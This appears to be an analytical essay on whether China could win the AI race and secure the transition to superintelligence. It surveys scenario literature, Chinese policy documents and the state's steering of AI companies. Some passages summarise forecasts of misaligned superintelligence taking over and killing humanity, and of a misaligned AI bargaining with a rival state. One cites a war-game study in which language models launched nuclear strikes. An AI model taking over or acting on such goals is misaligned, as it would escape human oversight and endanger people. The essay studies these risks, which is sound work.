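# China as the state that secures the AI transition

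## What it means for one state to secure the AI transition

The AI transition is the passage from today's artificial intelligence to systems far more capable than people. It includes a dangerous period when such systems could escape their makers' control, help someone build weapons of mass destruction or lead great powers into war. Some writers call the end of that period the "exit". A theory of victory explains how the transition could end well and who or what would bring that about. In one well-known family of theories, a single country, nearly always the United States, pulls ahead and uses its lead to make the world safe. A less examined possibility is that the Chinese state takes that lead, and that its leaders decide how everyone else leaves the dangerous period.

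Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people, and superintelligence is AI that does it far better than the best people. Progress towards either depends heavily on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Engineers measure compute in arithmetic operations. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), a forecast written as a story, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 of them.

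Most of the argument rests on the idea of decisive advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as "decisive strategic advantage". Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, starts from the definition that an actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor can have such an advantage without using it, and Bostrom calls a world in which someone has used it fully a "singleton", meaning a world with a single decision-making body at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

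### How one state could end the dangerous period

A state in this role would have to outpace its rivals, stop the projects it considers reckless, and set terms that the rest accept.

Outpacing depends on AI that does AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) surveys experts' public statements and identifies a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect the front-runner's lead to become self-reinforcing once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) quantifies this with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company using AI makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would make in a week and a half without it. If the leader's multiplier is 3 and the pursuer's is 1.5, the leader gains another month and a half of ordinary progress on the pursuer every month. Kokotajlo and colleagues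 expect diminishing returns and eventually hard limits, at which point others can catch up. A state that wants to use its lead to secure the transition therefore has to do so before the gap closes.

This explains the interest in stopping other AI programmes. Amadori and colleagues describe a leader that shuts them all down, by threat or by military action. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told employees in October 2026 about three proposals that the industry has discussed for developing AI safely. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs.

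*Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives the fullest account of the terms a leading state might offer. He models them on nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted the regime, and backed the bargain with military power. Once it is clear that America will win the AI contest, he argues, it should promise China non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits, in return for safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He calls a treaty before that point "fanciful", because a few months' lead could be decisive and both sides would be tempted to break out. Nothing in this mechanism requires the leader to be American, so China could make the same offer to the United States if it were ahead.

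Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence packs a century of military invention into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's technological edge in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead would probably overcome even an enemy's nuclear deterrent, through sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and thousands of interceptors for every missile.

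Mateusz doubts that being much more powerful is enough. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have driven off everyone who tried to make contact. This example is weak because, as he partly concedes, no state has had much reason to force the matter. The wars are better evidence, but they were attempts to remake a country, while ending the dangerous period requires only that nobody else runs a reckless AI project. A large data centre is also easier to find than an insurgency. But none of those opponents had nuclear weapons, and both America and China do. Whether superior power would be enough therefore depends largely on Aschenbrenner's claim about nuclear deterrents, which he supports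 with inventions he can imagine but has not shown to be possible.

### Four conditions for China

For China to be the state that does all this, four things must hold together:

1. Its developers reach the lead.
2. The party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, commands the leading systems.
3. The systems do what they are told.
4. The lead becomes power over others.

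Talk of "China winning" treats these as one thing, though one can easily happen without the others. A Chinese company could build the best model in the world while officials are slow to understand its abilities, or want it for factories rather than strategy. Whether China's leaders seek superintelligence at all is in dispute. The party-state could also have the best systems and find that they pursue goals of their own, a failure that researchers call misalignment. Amadori and colleagues say that control also divides the dominance doctrine from what they call the extinction doctrine. Both camps expect fast progress and enormously powerful AI, but they disagree about whether anyone will be able to keep it under control.

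Even an obedient AI system might make its owner's economy richer without giving it the means to order Washington around. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AGI brings wealth or influence only if it can do particular valuable tasks at a better price than the alternatives, and that it will sometimes fail to bring either. He names five channels through which AGI could shift power between China and the United States: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political after-effects. The last two could well leave the country that has AGI weaker.

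All four conditions must hold, so the outcome is less likely than it seems when each is considered separately. To illustrate, if each had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The conditions may also be correlated. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025) that a slow climb from AI that can do all coding to superintelligence would favour China, which would have time to catch up on compute and put its larger numbers of robots and researchers to work. A slow climb would also give everyone longer to learn how to control the systems. If he is right, control would be easier in the scenarios where China leads, for reasons unrelated to Chinese skill at safety.

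The same list applies to the United States, with the US government in place of the party-state, and Aschenbrenner's plan requires every item on it. Amadori and colleagues add that a state that wins the race may not stay stable at home.

### What the written scenarios assume about China

In most written scenarios, China is close behind the United States and keeps up by taking something from the Americans. In 2024 Aschenbrenner ranked Chinese models with those of second-tier American laboratories at best, but he expected Beijing to mobilise once it understood what AGI meant. It would outbuild the United States, above all in electricity, since in a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as America has in total. It would make do with an older manufacturing process for chips, and it would steal either the algorithms or the finished model's weights, the trained numbers that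 determine how the model behaves. On this account, a Chinese victory would result largely from American negligence, because Aschenbrenner considered security at American laboratories so poor that theft would be almost trivial, and he expected a reasonably comfortable American lead if they fixed it.

*AI 2027* imagines how China might steal an American company's model weights. By mid-2026 in the scenario, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute and makes chips three years behind the best. Its top company, "DeepCent", a stand-in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others, trails the American leader, "OpenBrain", by six months. The General Secretary nationalises AI research and sends more than 80 per cent of new chips to a single site beside the Tianwan nuclear plant. China still falls behind on algorithms, so its intelligence services plan to steal OpenBrain's weights, a file of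 several terabytes on a well-guarded server. They expect to manage this perhaps once, so they must choose between taking the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one that may be out of reach. They eventually steal its successor, Agent-2, and the rivalry intensifies.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the competitors press on, a misaligned superintelligence takes over and humanity dies out. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee of OpenBrain's leaders and American officials has a superintelligence that serves it, and the committee uses its power fairly well. China also has a superintelligence by then, but it is weaker and misaligned. The Americans make a deal with that superintelligence rather than with the Chinese government, giving it resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. So even in the ending that goes well, the party-state fails on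 control, although in this story it meets the condition of command more completely than any real government has.

*2028* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sets out two futures. In the good one, Washington tightens its export controls, the legal limits on selling AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. It also curbs distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the bad one, Chinese laboratories get American chips through smuggling, data centres abroad and looser rules, continue distilling, and trail by only a few months. The company's introduction raises the prospect of China "even overtaking America", but the scenario itself goes no further than a close race. In it, China gains by deploying slightly weaker models faster, in the economy, in the armed forces and in cheap data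 centres across the Global South. Anthropic assumes that Chinese laboratories have the talent but lack the compute, which leaves little room for China to get ahead with its own technology.

China comes out ahead in two of the four futures that Sam Brannen of OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team describes in *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, an issue of the company's newsletter, *The Prompt*, from around the end of 2025. In "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics", China takes the lead in models, chips and adoption because of relief from export controls, Chinese breakthroughs and an American economic slowdown. In "China's AI+ World", the United States keeps adding compute, but China gains on cost, customisation and scale of deployment, and more and more countries come to prefer it as a partner. Brannen looks two years ahead, and in both futures China wins market share, but no state gains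 a decisive advantage.

Only Dean follows a Chinese victory through to the end, in a scenario he wrote over three Sundays. In its slow branch, China has caught up in chipmaking tools by 2034 and fills its chip factories with robots. A Chinese company pays $500 for computing power that costs an American one $2,500. The Americans turn to sabotage, and China blockades Taiwan and retaliates through its spies. By April 2035 China has AI that is superhuman at AI research, and the Americans are four months behind. China spends two of those months putting about half its resources into alignment, the work of making systems follow the goals set for them, and then trains a cheap superintelligence. That system takes charge of nearly a billion robots, doubles their number and China's compute every month, and builds air defences that can stop intercontinental missiles, and the United States surrenders.

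All four conditions hold here because Dean wrote them into the story. He says China keeps control in it because he paired its victory with slow progress, and he does not think China is more likely than America to prevent an AI takeover. After talking to experts, he also came to expect Chinese chipmaking to take longer, and he now puts his original timetable at about the 30th percentile of his range instead of the middle.

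### Who writes the scenarios

Most of this literature comes from the United States, and some of it comes from companies with money at stake. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones and asks Washington to restrict those competitors' access to chips. OpenAI (2025) warned in its Economic Blueprint that $175 billion of waiting investment would flow to Chinese-backed projects if America did not attract it, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called the contest "zero-sum" in Brunswick Review's *A Race for the World*. An article in The Wire China describes the race to AGI as a misleading narrative that AI companies use to call for new energy infrastructure and lighter regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the idea of decisive advantage became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, along with the beliefs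 that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly.

An author with a stake in the subject can still be right, but that stake may help explain what the company scenarios cover. They focus on export rules, power supply and distillation, all of which Washington can act on, and give very little space to politics inside Beijing. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, instead sorted its five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and how concentrated development is, not by the contest between China and America.

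### Winning is not the same as ending the danger

The claim that China's winning would end the danger needs its own evidence, separate from the evidence that China could win. The difference is clearest in OpenAI's two Chinese futures, since a country can sell its AI to the world while every other laboratory carries on as before.

A narrow win might make things worse. Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a two-year lead can pause for safety work during an intelligence explosion, but a country with a two-month lead cannot. He is writing about the United States, but his reasoning applies equally to China, and a country that comes from behind is likely to have only a small lead.

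A state that loses the race might still be able to threaten the winner. One reader of Dean's story objected that the Americans, with AI that was weaker but still superhuman, could develop cheap and terrible weapons and threaten to use them. China's missile shield would not stop a bomb in a shipping container or an engineered disease, so the result would be a stand-off, not a settlement. This is a good objection, because the loser needs only one such weapon that the leader can't stop. American planners already think about coming second. CNAS advises Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. The runner-up's strongest reason to lash out is the belief that the first to arrive takes everything. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises about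 the arrival of AGI at the research organisation RAND, in which the participants who believed in a first-mover advantage were the ones who wanted a more aggressive American response.

The danger could also end without any one state winning. In *AI 2040* (2026), Larsen, Dean, Kokotajlo and colleagues propose a "Plan A" in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each power deliberately leaves its compute open to destruction by the others, so that none can safely break away. China's part in the plan is to agree to the deal and keep to it.

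## Whether China's leaders are seeking superintelligence

Several of China's AI companies say openly that they want to build AGI. The country's leaders are much vaguer, and specialists who read the same official documents disagree about what those leaders want. They disagree partly over how to translate one Chinese term. They also tend to conflate whether Beijing wants AGI with whether it is racing the United States to get there first, though a government may want a technology and be content to have it second.

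### One term with two meanings

Chinese writers use the term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) for both AGI and general-purpose AI. The first two characters mean "general" or "for common use", and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". General-purpose AI is a system that handles many kinds of task instead of one, which includes any large chatbot.

In 2023 the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, met under Xi Jinping and called on the country to 重视通用人工智能发展. This can be translated as "attach importance to developing AGI", which would mean that China's leaders had made human-level AI a goal within months of ChatGPT's release. But the term translated as "AGI" can also mean "general-purpose AI", and the leaders may have been responding to chatbots and calling for China to develop good ones.

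The Party's newspapers often explain such phrases afterwards, and People's Daily explained this one later that year, contrasting general AI with "specialized AI" that can do only set tasks. In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, cites this explanation and concludes that the Politburo meant general AI in this modest sense. The passage he translates is less clear. Its writer calls general AI "strong AI", an old name for machines that think as people do, and expects it to solve new problems creatively. But the writer's example is a system that combines text, images and speech and applies past experience to a new task, which ordinary commercial models now do. The writer probably was not drawing the distinction American readers hope to find, between the modest and ambitious meanings of general AI.

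ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the argument as a dialogue between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic notes that the same People's Daily article described general AI as being in its "early stages". The believer responds with a newer article, published in February 2025 by Gao Wen, who heads the Pengcheng Lab and once briefed Xi on AI. Gao wrote that the field was moving from weak AI to strong AI.

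Project names are also an unreliable guide to what China's leaders are seeking. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a paper from CSET at Georgetown University, describes a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform" that Huawei, a local high-tech zone and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced in 2021. The partners presented it as a basis for AGI under China's own control, but its immediate purpose was to get AI into the city's industry, science and commerce.

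### The case that Beijing wants adoption

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (June 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, found little evidence that China's leaders were directing an AGI effort. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), quote his conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and add that they do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

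That September, in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that Beijing instead hopes using AI across the economy will help China move beyond growth based on cheap exports. By their account, most influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near and see today's methods as a promising but probably inadequate route to it. They also say it is unclear whether the top leaders consider AGI desirable at all.

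Chan attributes the official calm to what people in China believe about the technology. Chinese executives who talk about AGI do not offer the very short timelines common among their American counterparts, and they do not expect the first country to reach AGI to win everything. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI, said that once someone has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams copy it quickly and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. Officials class AI with electricity and the internet, and Chan points out that nobody "won" the internet.

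He then argues that a leadership racing towards AGI would have rushed to import Nvidia's H200 chips, put the country's scattered data centres under one command and told its laboratories to stop giving away their best models. In February 2026 Beijing was doing none of this. In testimony to a US House of Representatives committee that April, Chan (2026) said directly that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI".

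These signs are strong evidence against a state-run crash programme, but weaker evidence about what China will end up building. The US government has not taken over data centres either, and it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not raced consistently. Yet American companies are trying to build AGI. China's openness may also not last. After the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) reported in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that laboratories felt no pressure to close their models, but also that the Chinese government was considering limits on exporting them.

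### The race as a Western story

Critics of the race narrative have good evidence about where it comes from. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. An official came to believe that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In *Shooting the Suns*, Nicholas Bequelin (2026) argues that talk of a race hides China's own history with technology. Deng Xiaoping made science central to modernisation after 1978, and most citizens have since seen their lives improve, while the state has kept strict control over speech and organisation. On this view, Chinese leaders would have reasons to want AI even without an American rival.

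There are fewer independent critics than publications. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the 2025 paper and co-wrote both the Wire China article and the research behind the Transformer article. Rendall and colleagues rely on his work. Evidence that American companies profit from the idea of a race does not establish whether China is in one. Ó hÉigeartaigh also acknowledged that he had no insight into China's defence sector, where a hidden programme would be most likely.

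The claim that China is racing toward superintelligence could also be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if this narrative takes hold. American officials who exaggerate China's ambitions could therefore encourage it to race.

### The case that AGI is already policy

Matthew Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, interprets the same record as showing a steady rise in official interest in AGI. Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, starts with the national AI plan of 2017, which lists "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among its research topics, a phrase Chan dismisses as a passing mention. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore the "uncharted zones" of AI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and national ministries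 backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), and from 2023 other provinces offered competitions and subsidies. A contest in Anhui drew more than 300 teams. In April 2025 Shanghai officials divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence, and Xi told the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI.

Johnson argues that frontier research and adoption support each other, so Beijing does not have to choose between them. This is a sound reply to the claim that the push for adoption proves China's leaders are indifferent to AGI. Much of his other evidence, however, depends on a generous reading. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to plan for "general large models and industry-specific large models" (通用大模型和行业专用大模型). The characters for AGI do not appear there, and the contrast with "industry-specific" shows that "general" means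 not tied to a single industry. Johnson nonetheless concludes that AGI had entered "the operating system of national industrial strategy". He draws a similar conclusion from AI Plus, the August 2025 adoption plan, in which Chan finds no direct reference to AGI.

Xi did not use the term in April 2025 either. Chan treats this as evidence against China having an AGI policy, while Johnson calls the speech a "tacit endorsement". If both using the term and omitting it support Johnson's thesis, it is hard to see what evidence could count against it.

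Some of his evidence holds up. BIGAI's task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of people, which goes well beyond all-purpose software. The city of Beijing's 2023 measures include "exploring new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-like designs. Chatbots already existed by then, so officials seeking new paths probably had something further off in mind. In March 2026, similar wording appeared in national policy, in a line of the 15th Five-Year Plan on exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious verb "exploring" as a sign that the central government has not committed to any approach. That is fair, but the line is stronger than anything Chan had found in central policy a month earlier.

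The Chinese state has therefore funded research aimed at AGI since at least 2020. Johnson does not show that this work takes priority over AI adoption, or that anyone in the leadership expects it to succeed soon.

### Founders who name the goal

The companies' aims are clearer. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview, "Our destination is AGI," using the English abbreviation. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, says the company set out to explore what AGI ultimately is. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, gave a keynote at the January 2026 summit where Yao spoke. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Zhipu and Tsinghua University hosted the summit, which was called AGI-Next.

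In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zhang describes reaching AGI by building a "brain" that handles language, images and judgements about the physical world, then giving it hands and feet. The system would use the results of its actions as a training signal and modify itself. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, told an audience in 2025 that AGI is only a starting point and that AI will move on to superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

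Johnson cites Wu's words as a sign of what the party-state believes, but they are weak evidence of that because Wu is a chief executive with investors to impress. Zhu Songchun, the director of BIGAI, says in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* that most people at companies who talk about AGI haven't researched it deeply and use the term to raise funds. Zhu also has an interest in the matter, since he doubts that scaling up language models will produce AGI and leads a publicly funded alternative.

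The founders' statements do show what Beijing tolerates. Xi met Liang in 2025, and Premier Li Qiang invited the founder of MiniMax, which also aims to build AGI, to a meeting early in 2026. Both leaders must have known what these companies say they are building. Chan adds that a government hiding an AGI programme would probably stop its executives from using the word so freely. This is only weak evidence against the idea that China has a secret programme, because American executives talk about AGI constantly and Chinese executives can do the same without revealing any particular project.

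### Two military professors on AGI

A much franker discussion appeared in the military press on 21 January 2025, when PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), gave a full page to "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng. Both work at the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu has held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Xi signed the order for one of his decorations. The translation problem hardly arises here, because the article gives the Chinese term once and then uses "AGI" in Latin letters, and the editor's note describes AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans.

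Rong and Hu expect AGI to accelerate science and technology as a whole, not just to improve existing weapons. They say planners must treat it as a priority in future operations.

They worry most about surprise attack. They argue that AGI favours the attacker, so the best defence becomes striking first, and countries that fear each other have more reason to go to war. Better intelligence might prevent some of the miscalculations that start wars, but it might also make commanders overconfident. Because nobody has experience with AGI, each side could easily overestimate the other. Their closing advice is to learn how to work with AGI and how to guard against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike".

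China's leaders face a dilemma over deterrence, because AGI deters much less if people keep the authority to fire, but handing over that authority lets machines decide who lives and who dies. The article mentions an experiment in which language models playing a war game launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral posture.

The paper also leaves open whether people could control a powerful AGI. It cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who has said he has never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent. Still, it insists that AI must remain under human control and share human values.

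The article shows that at least some people in China's security establishment think about AGI the way worried Americans do, but it is weak evidence of policy. It ran on page seven, in a forum for military debate, and much of it consists of questions. PLA Daily's editors check what they print against Party and military positions, so discussing AGI was evidently permissible, but this does not show that China's leaders have decided to build it. Rong and Hu mostly urge vigilance, including against someone else's AGI, and propose no Chinese programme. No visible debate followed, and PLA writers in 2025 and 2026 concentrated on practical matters such as procurement, command systems and the use of DeepSeek's models. Officers who doubt that anyone can control AGI might advise their leaders against building it.

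### What Xi and his diplomats said in 2026

Xi came somewhat closer to the subject on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He asked how humans can get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, according to People's Daily's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). Premier Li had spoken for the government the year before. Sylvia Ma reads Xi's presence as a sign that Beijing is making AI central to its geopolitical strategy, rather than just a technology priority, in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (2026).

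Xi's question about how to live with thinking machines shows that he no longer treats AI quite like the internet, but he may still not want to build the most powerful ones. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in the same speech he encouraged open-source development, called for AI to remain always under human control, and objected to placing one country's security above that of others. A leader declaring a race would be unlikely to choose these points, but one whose country was behind might, because openness and shared rules disadvantage the front-runner more than the pursuer.

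On 26 September, China's foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to President Donald Trump's switch from the term "AI" to "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). This courteous reply does not commit China to anything. The statements of 2026 make it harder to believe that China's leaders have given little thought to very advanced AI, but they barely strengthen the case that those leaders are seeking superintelligence.

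### Telling reluctance from secrecy or shortage

This public record has three possible explanations. China's leaders may not want superintelligence, perhaps because they fear it as a political threat. They may want it and be hiding that aim. Or they would pursue it openly if they had the computing power. They should behave differently in each case, and outsiders can partly observe the differences.

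| What to watch | Leaders do not want it | Leaders hide the aim | Leaders lack the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips, as supply improves | Most go to factories, hospitals and public services | Many go to sites whose purpose nobody explains | Most go to larger training runs |
| The best models | Companies keep publishing them | Companies publish weaker models and hold back stronger ones | Companies publish them while they are behind |
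| Leading researchers | They publish and travel freely | They disappear from journals and conferences | They publish, often on saving compute |
| Research on self-improving AI | Officials restrict it or leave it unfunded | It moves into military or closed institutes | It grows as computing power does |

Several pieces of current evidence are consistent with a shortage of compute. Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said at the AGI-Next summit that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. Chan told Congress that Chinese laboratories concentrate on efficiency largely out of necessity. He also described a "Manhattan Project-like program" in China, but for semiconductors. All three kinds of leadership would want that programme, because the chips are useful whatever Beijing intends to do with them.

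If China's leaders lacked only compute, they should have bought all the Nvidia chips they could, so their hesitation is harder to explain. They might still have judged that depending on an American supplier was the greater danger. The evidence of secrecy consists of little more than hints. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States over security concerns, but a government would also do that to protect ordinary commercial secrets.

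The most informative test will come when Chinese companies have enough good chips of their own. If the largest training runs stay small while factories and hospitals use the new capacity, reluctance becomes the better explanation. If the runs grow as fast as the chip supply, a shortage of compute was the main thing holding China back in 2026. A secret programme would be the hardest of the three to recognise. Its most likely early sign is a gap between the number of chips China makes and the number outsiders can find in use.

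## How the party-state directs AI companies

Private companies own most of China's leading AI laboratories. The second condition for a Chinese victory, that the party-state commands the leading systems, therefore depends on how well officials can steer companies the state does not own. In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) quotes an official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show, and calls this arrangement "managed pluralism". In 2025 and 2026, Beijing was much better at stopping companies than at getting them to build specific things.

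### From the State Council to a laboratory

The AI Plus plan shows how goals pass down from the central government. The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the plan in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which it addressed to provincial governments and ministries, not to companies. The council wants AI used throughout science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

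The State Council did not say what its 70 per cent target is a percentage of. Its examples of smart devices include AI phones, computers and connected cars, so ordinary sales could bring China much closer to the target. The State Council set no target for how capable the best Chinese model should be.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, coordinates the work, and other bodies turn it into plans for their own sectors. The manufacturing plan, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises". *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025), the energy plan from the NDRC and the National Energy Administration, provides for research platforms and training bases. Provinces then adapt these plans to local conditions.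 The goal usually reaches companies as an offer of money, computing power or customers.

The money comes largely through state investment funds. The government typically puts in part of the capital, and fund managers raise the rest from local governments, state companies and private investors. A national AI fund started in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The third round of the national chip fund, set up in 2024, had 344 billion yuan ($47 billion). The State Council also asked in AI Plus for "patient capital" and better ways to judge the risks of state investments, because officials who may have to answer for every loss tend to avoid young companies.

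Cities subsidise computing power with vouchers that cover part of a company's bill at an approved data centre. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of these vouchers in 2025, a sum that matters more to start-ups than to laboratories training frontier models.

Procurement influences AI companies less directly. According to Yu, purchasing mandates, tax breaks and "informal guidance" push state-linked clouds and data centres away from Nvidia's chips and towards those of Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. This guarantees the Chinese chipmakers a minimum of demand, but a laboratory renting from such a cloud may have to adapt its software to chips it would not have chosen.

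Companies also need the state's permission to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. They must first pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, mainly because of rules on content. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such rules do little to protect the public and are partly a way for the state to signal support and coordinate the industry. Companies also help shape the rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced two earlier sets, on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and found that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies did much of the work of developing them. The process began because the Party was worried about online content, but the top leaders did not dictate the details.

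### What the Five-Year Plan leaves to companies

In March 2026, China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, lists 20 main indicators. Eight are binding, including grain capacity, carbon emissions and forest cover. The other 12 are "anticipatory", which in Chinese planning means that officials expect to meet them mainly through the market. Every economic and innovation indicator is anticipatory, and a widening gap between Chinese and American AI models would not breach the plan. The indicator closest to AI is the core digital industries' share of GDP, which is meant to rise from 10.5 per cent in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030.

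In EUCLERA's translation, the plan pledges "unconventional measures", and the priorities listed beside them are integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The list gives examples and may not be complete, but AI appears only in the following section, in milder language, and the first AI task there is to develop better chips. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise interprets the plan as putting broad use of AI ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. Reports of the plan often make it sound more like a mobilisation for AI. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), for example, describes the unconventional measures as a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields.

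China's planners promise companies that lead national research projects more freedom to choose the technical approach, pick partners and divide up the money. They want open competitions, several teams working on the same problem, prizes, and subsidies paid only after a project produces results. The government would have less reason to organise research this way if it already knew how to build AGI.

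The plan provides for nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing power, and for feasibility studies on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Officials could use the monitoring and scheduling to help small companies find spare chips, or to direct many companies' chips to one training run.

### The Party inside the company

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with three or more full Party members, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned enterprise, this body discusses and decides major questions. In a private company, it has a much smaller formal role, which is to guide and supervise the company in obeying the law and to promote its healthy development.

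The state also holds "golden shares" in some companies, which are tiny stakes that carry unusual influence. In 2021 an investor linked to the internet regulator bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. ByteDance runs some of China's most popular media apps, so the most likely purpose was to control content.

Party branches and golden shares let officials learn what a company is doing and tell it what they want. There is little public evidence that officials have used either to decide which models a laboratory trains. They may not need to, because a founder who depends on the state for licences, land and loans can guess what officials want without an order.

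### Competition that Beijing did not plan

*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) argues that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does. Chinese commentators call the result *neijuan*, or "involution", meaning competition so fierce that everyone works harder for less. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek made permanent a 75 per cent price cut on its V4-Pro model. Companies also poach one another's researchers, sometimes with offers worth millions.

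Provinces compete too. Lin counts more than thirty provincial governments, nearly all of them, backing their own AI champions, and notes that Anhui's development plan cites regional competition, not national security, as the reason for its spending. Some local governments also support companies based elsewhere. In March 2025, state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, a Beijing company, within about three weeks.

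Lin is right that this doesn't look like a single plan. But provincial governments are part of the party-state, so their rivalry is better evidence that the state struggles to coordinate itself than that markets determine what happens. The rivalry has also given China many laboratories to choose from, though it has meant paying for similar projects many times over.

Private money is much scarcer in China than in the United States, which is one reason state funds matter. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, though such counts miss much of China's state funding. Price wars make the shortage worse, since investors have little reason to finance a product that competitors will soon offer almost free.

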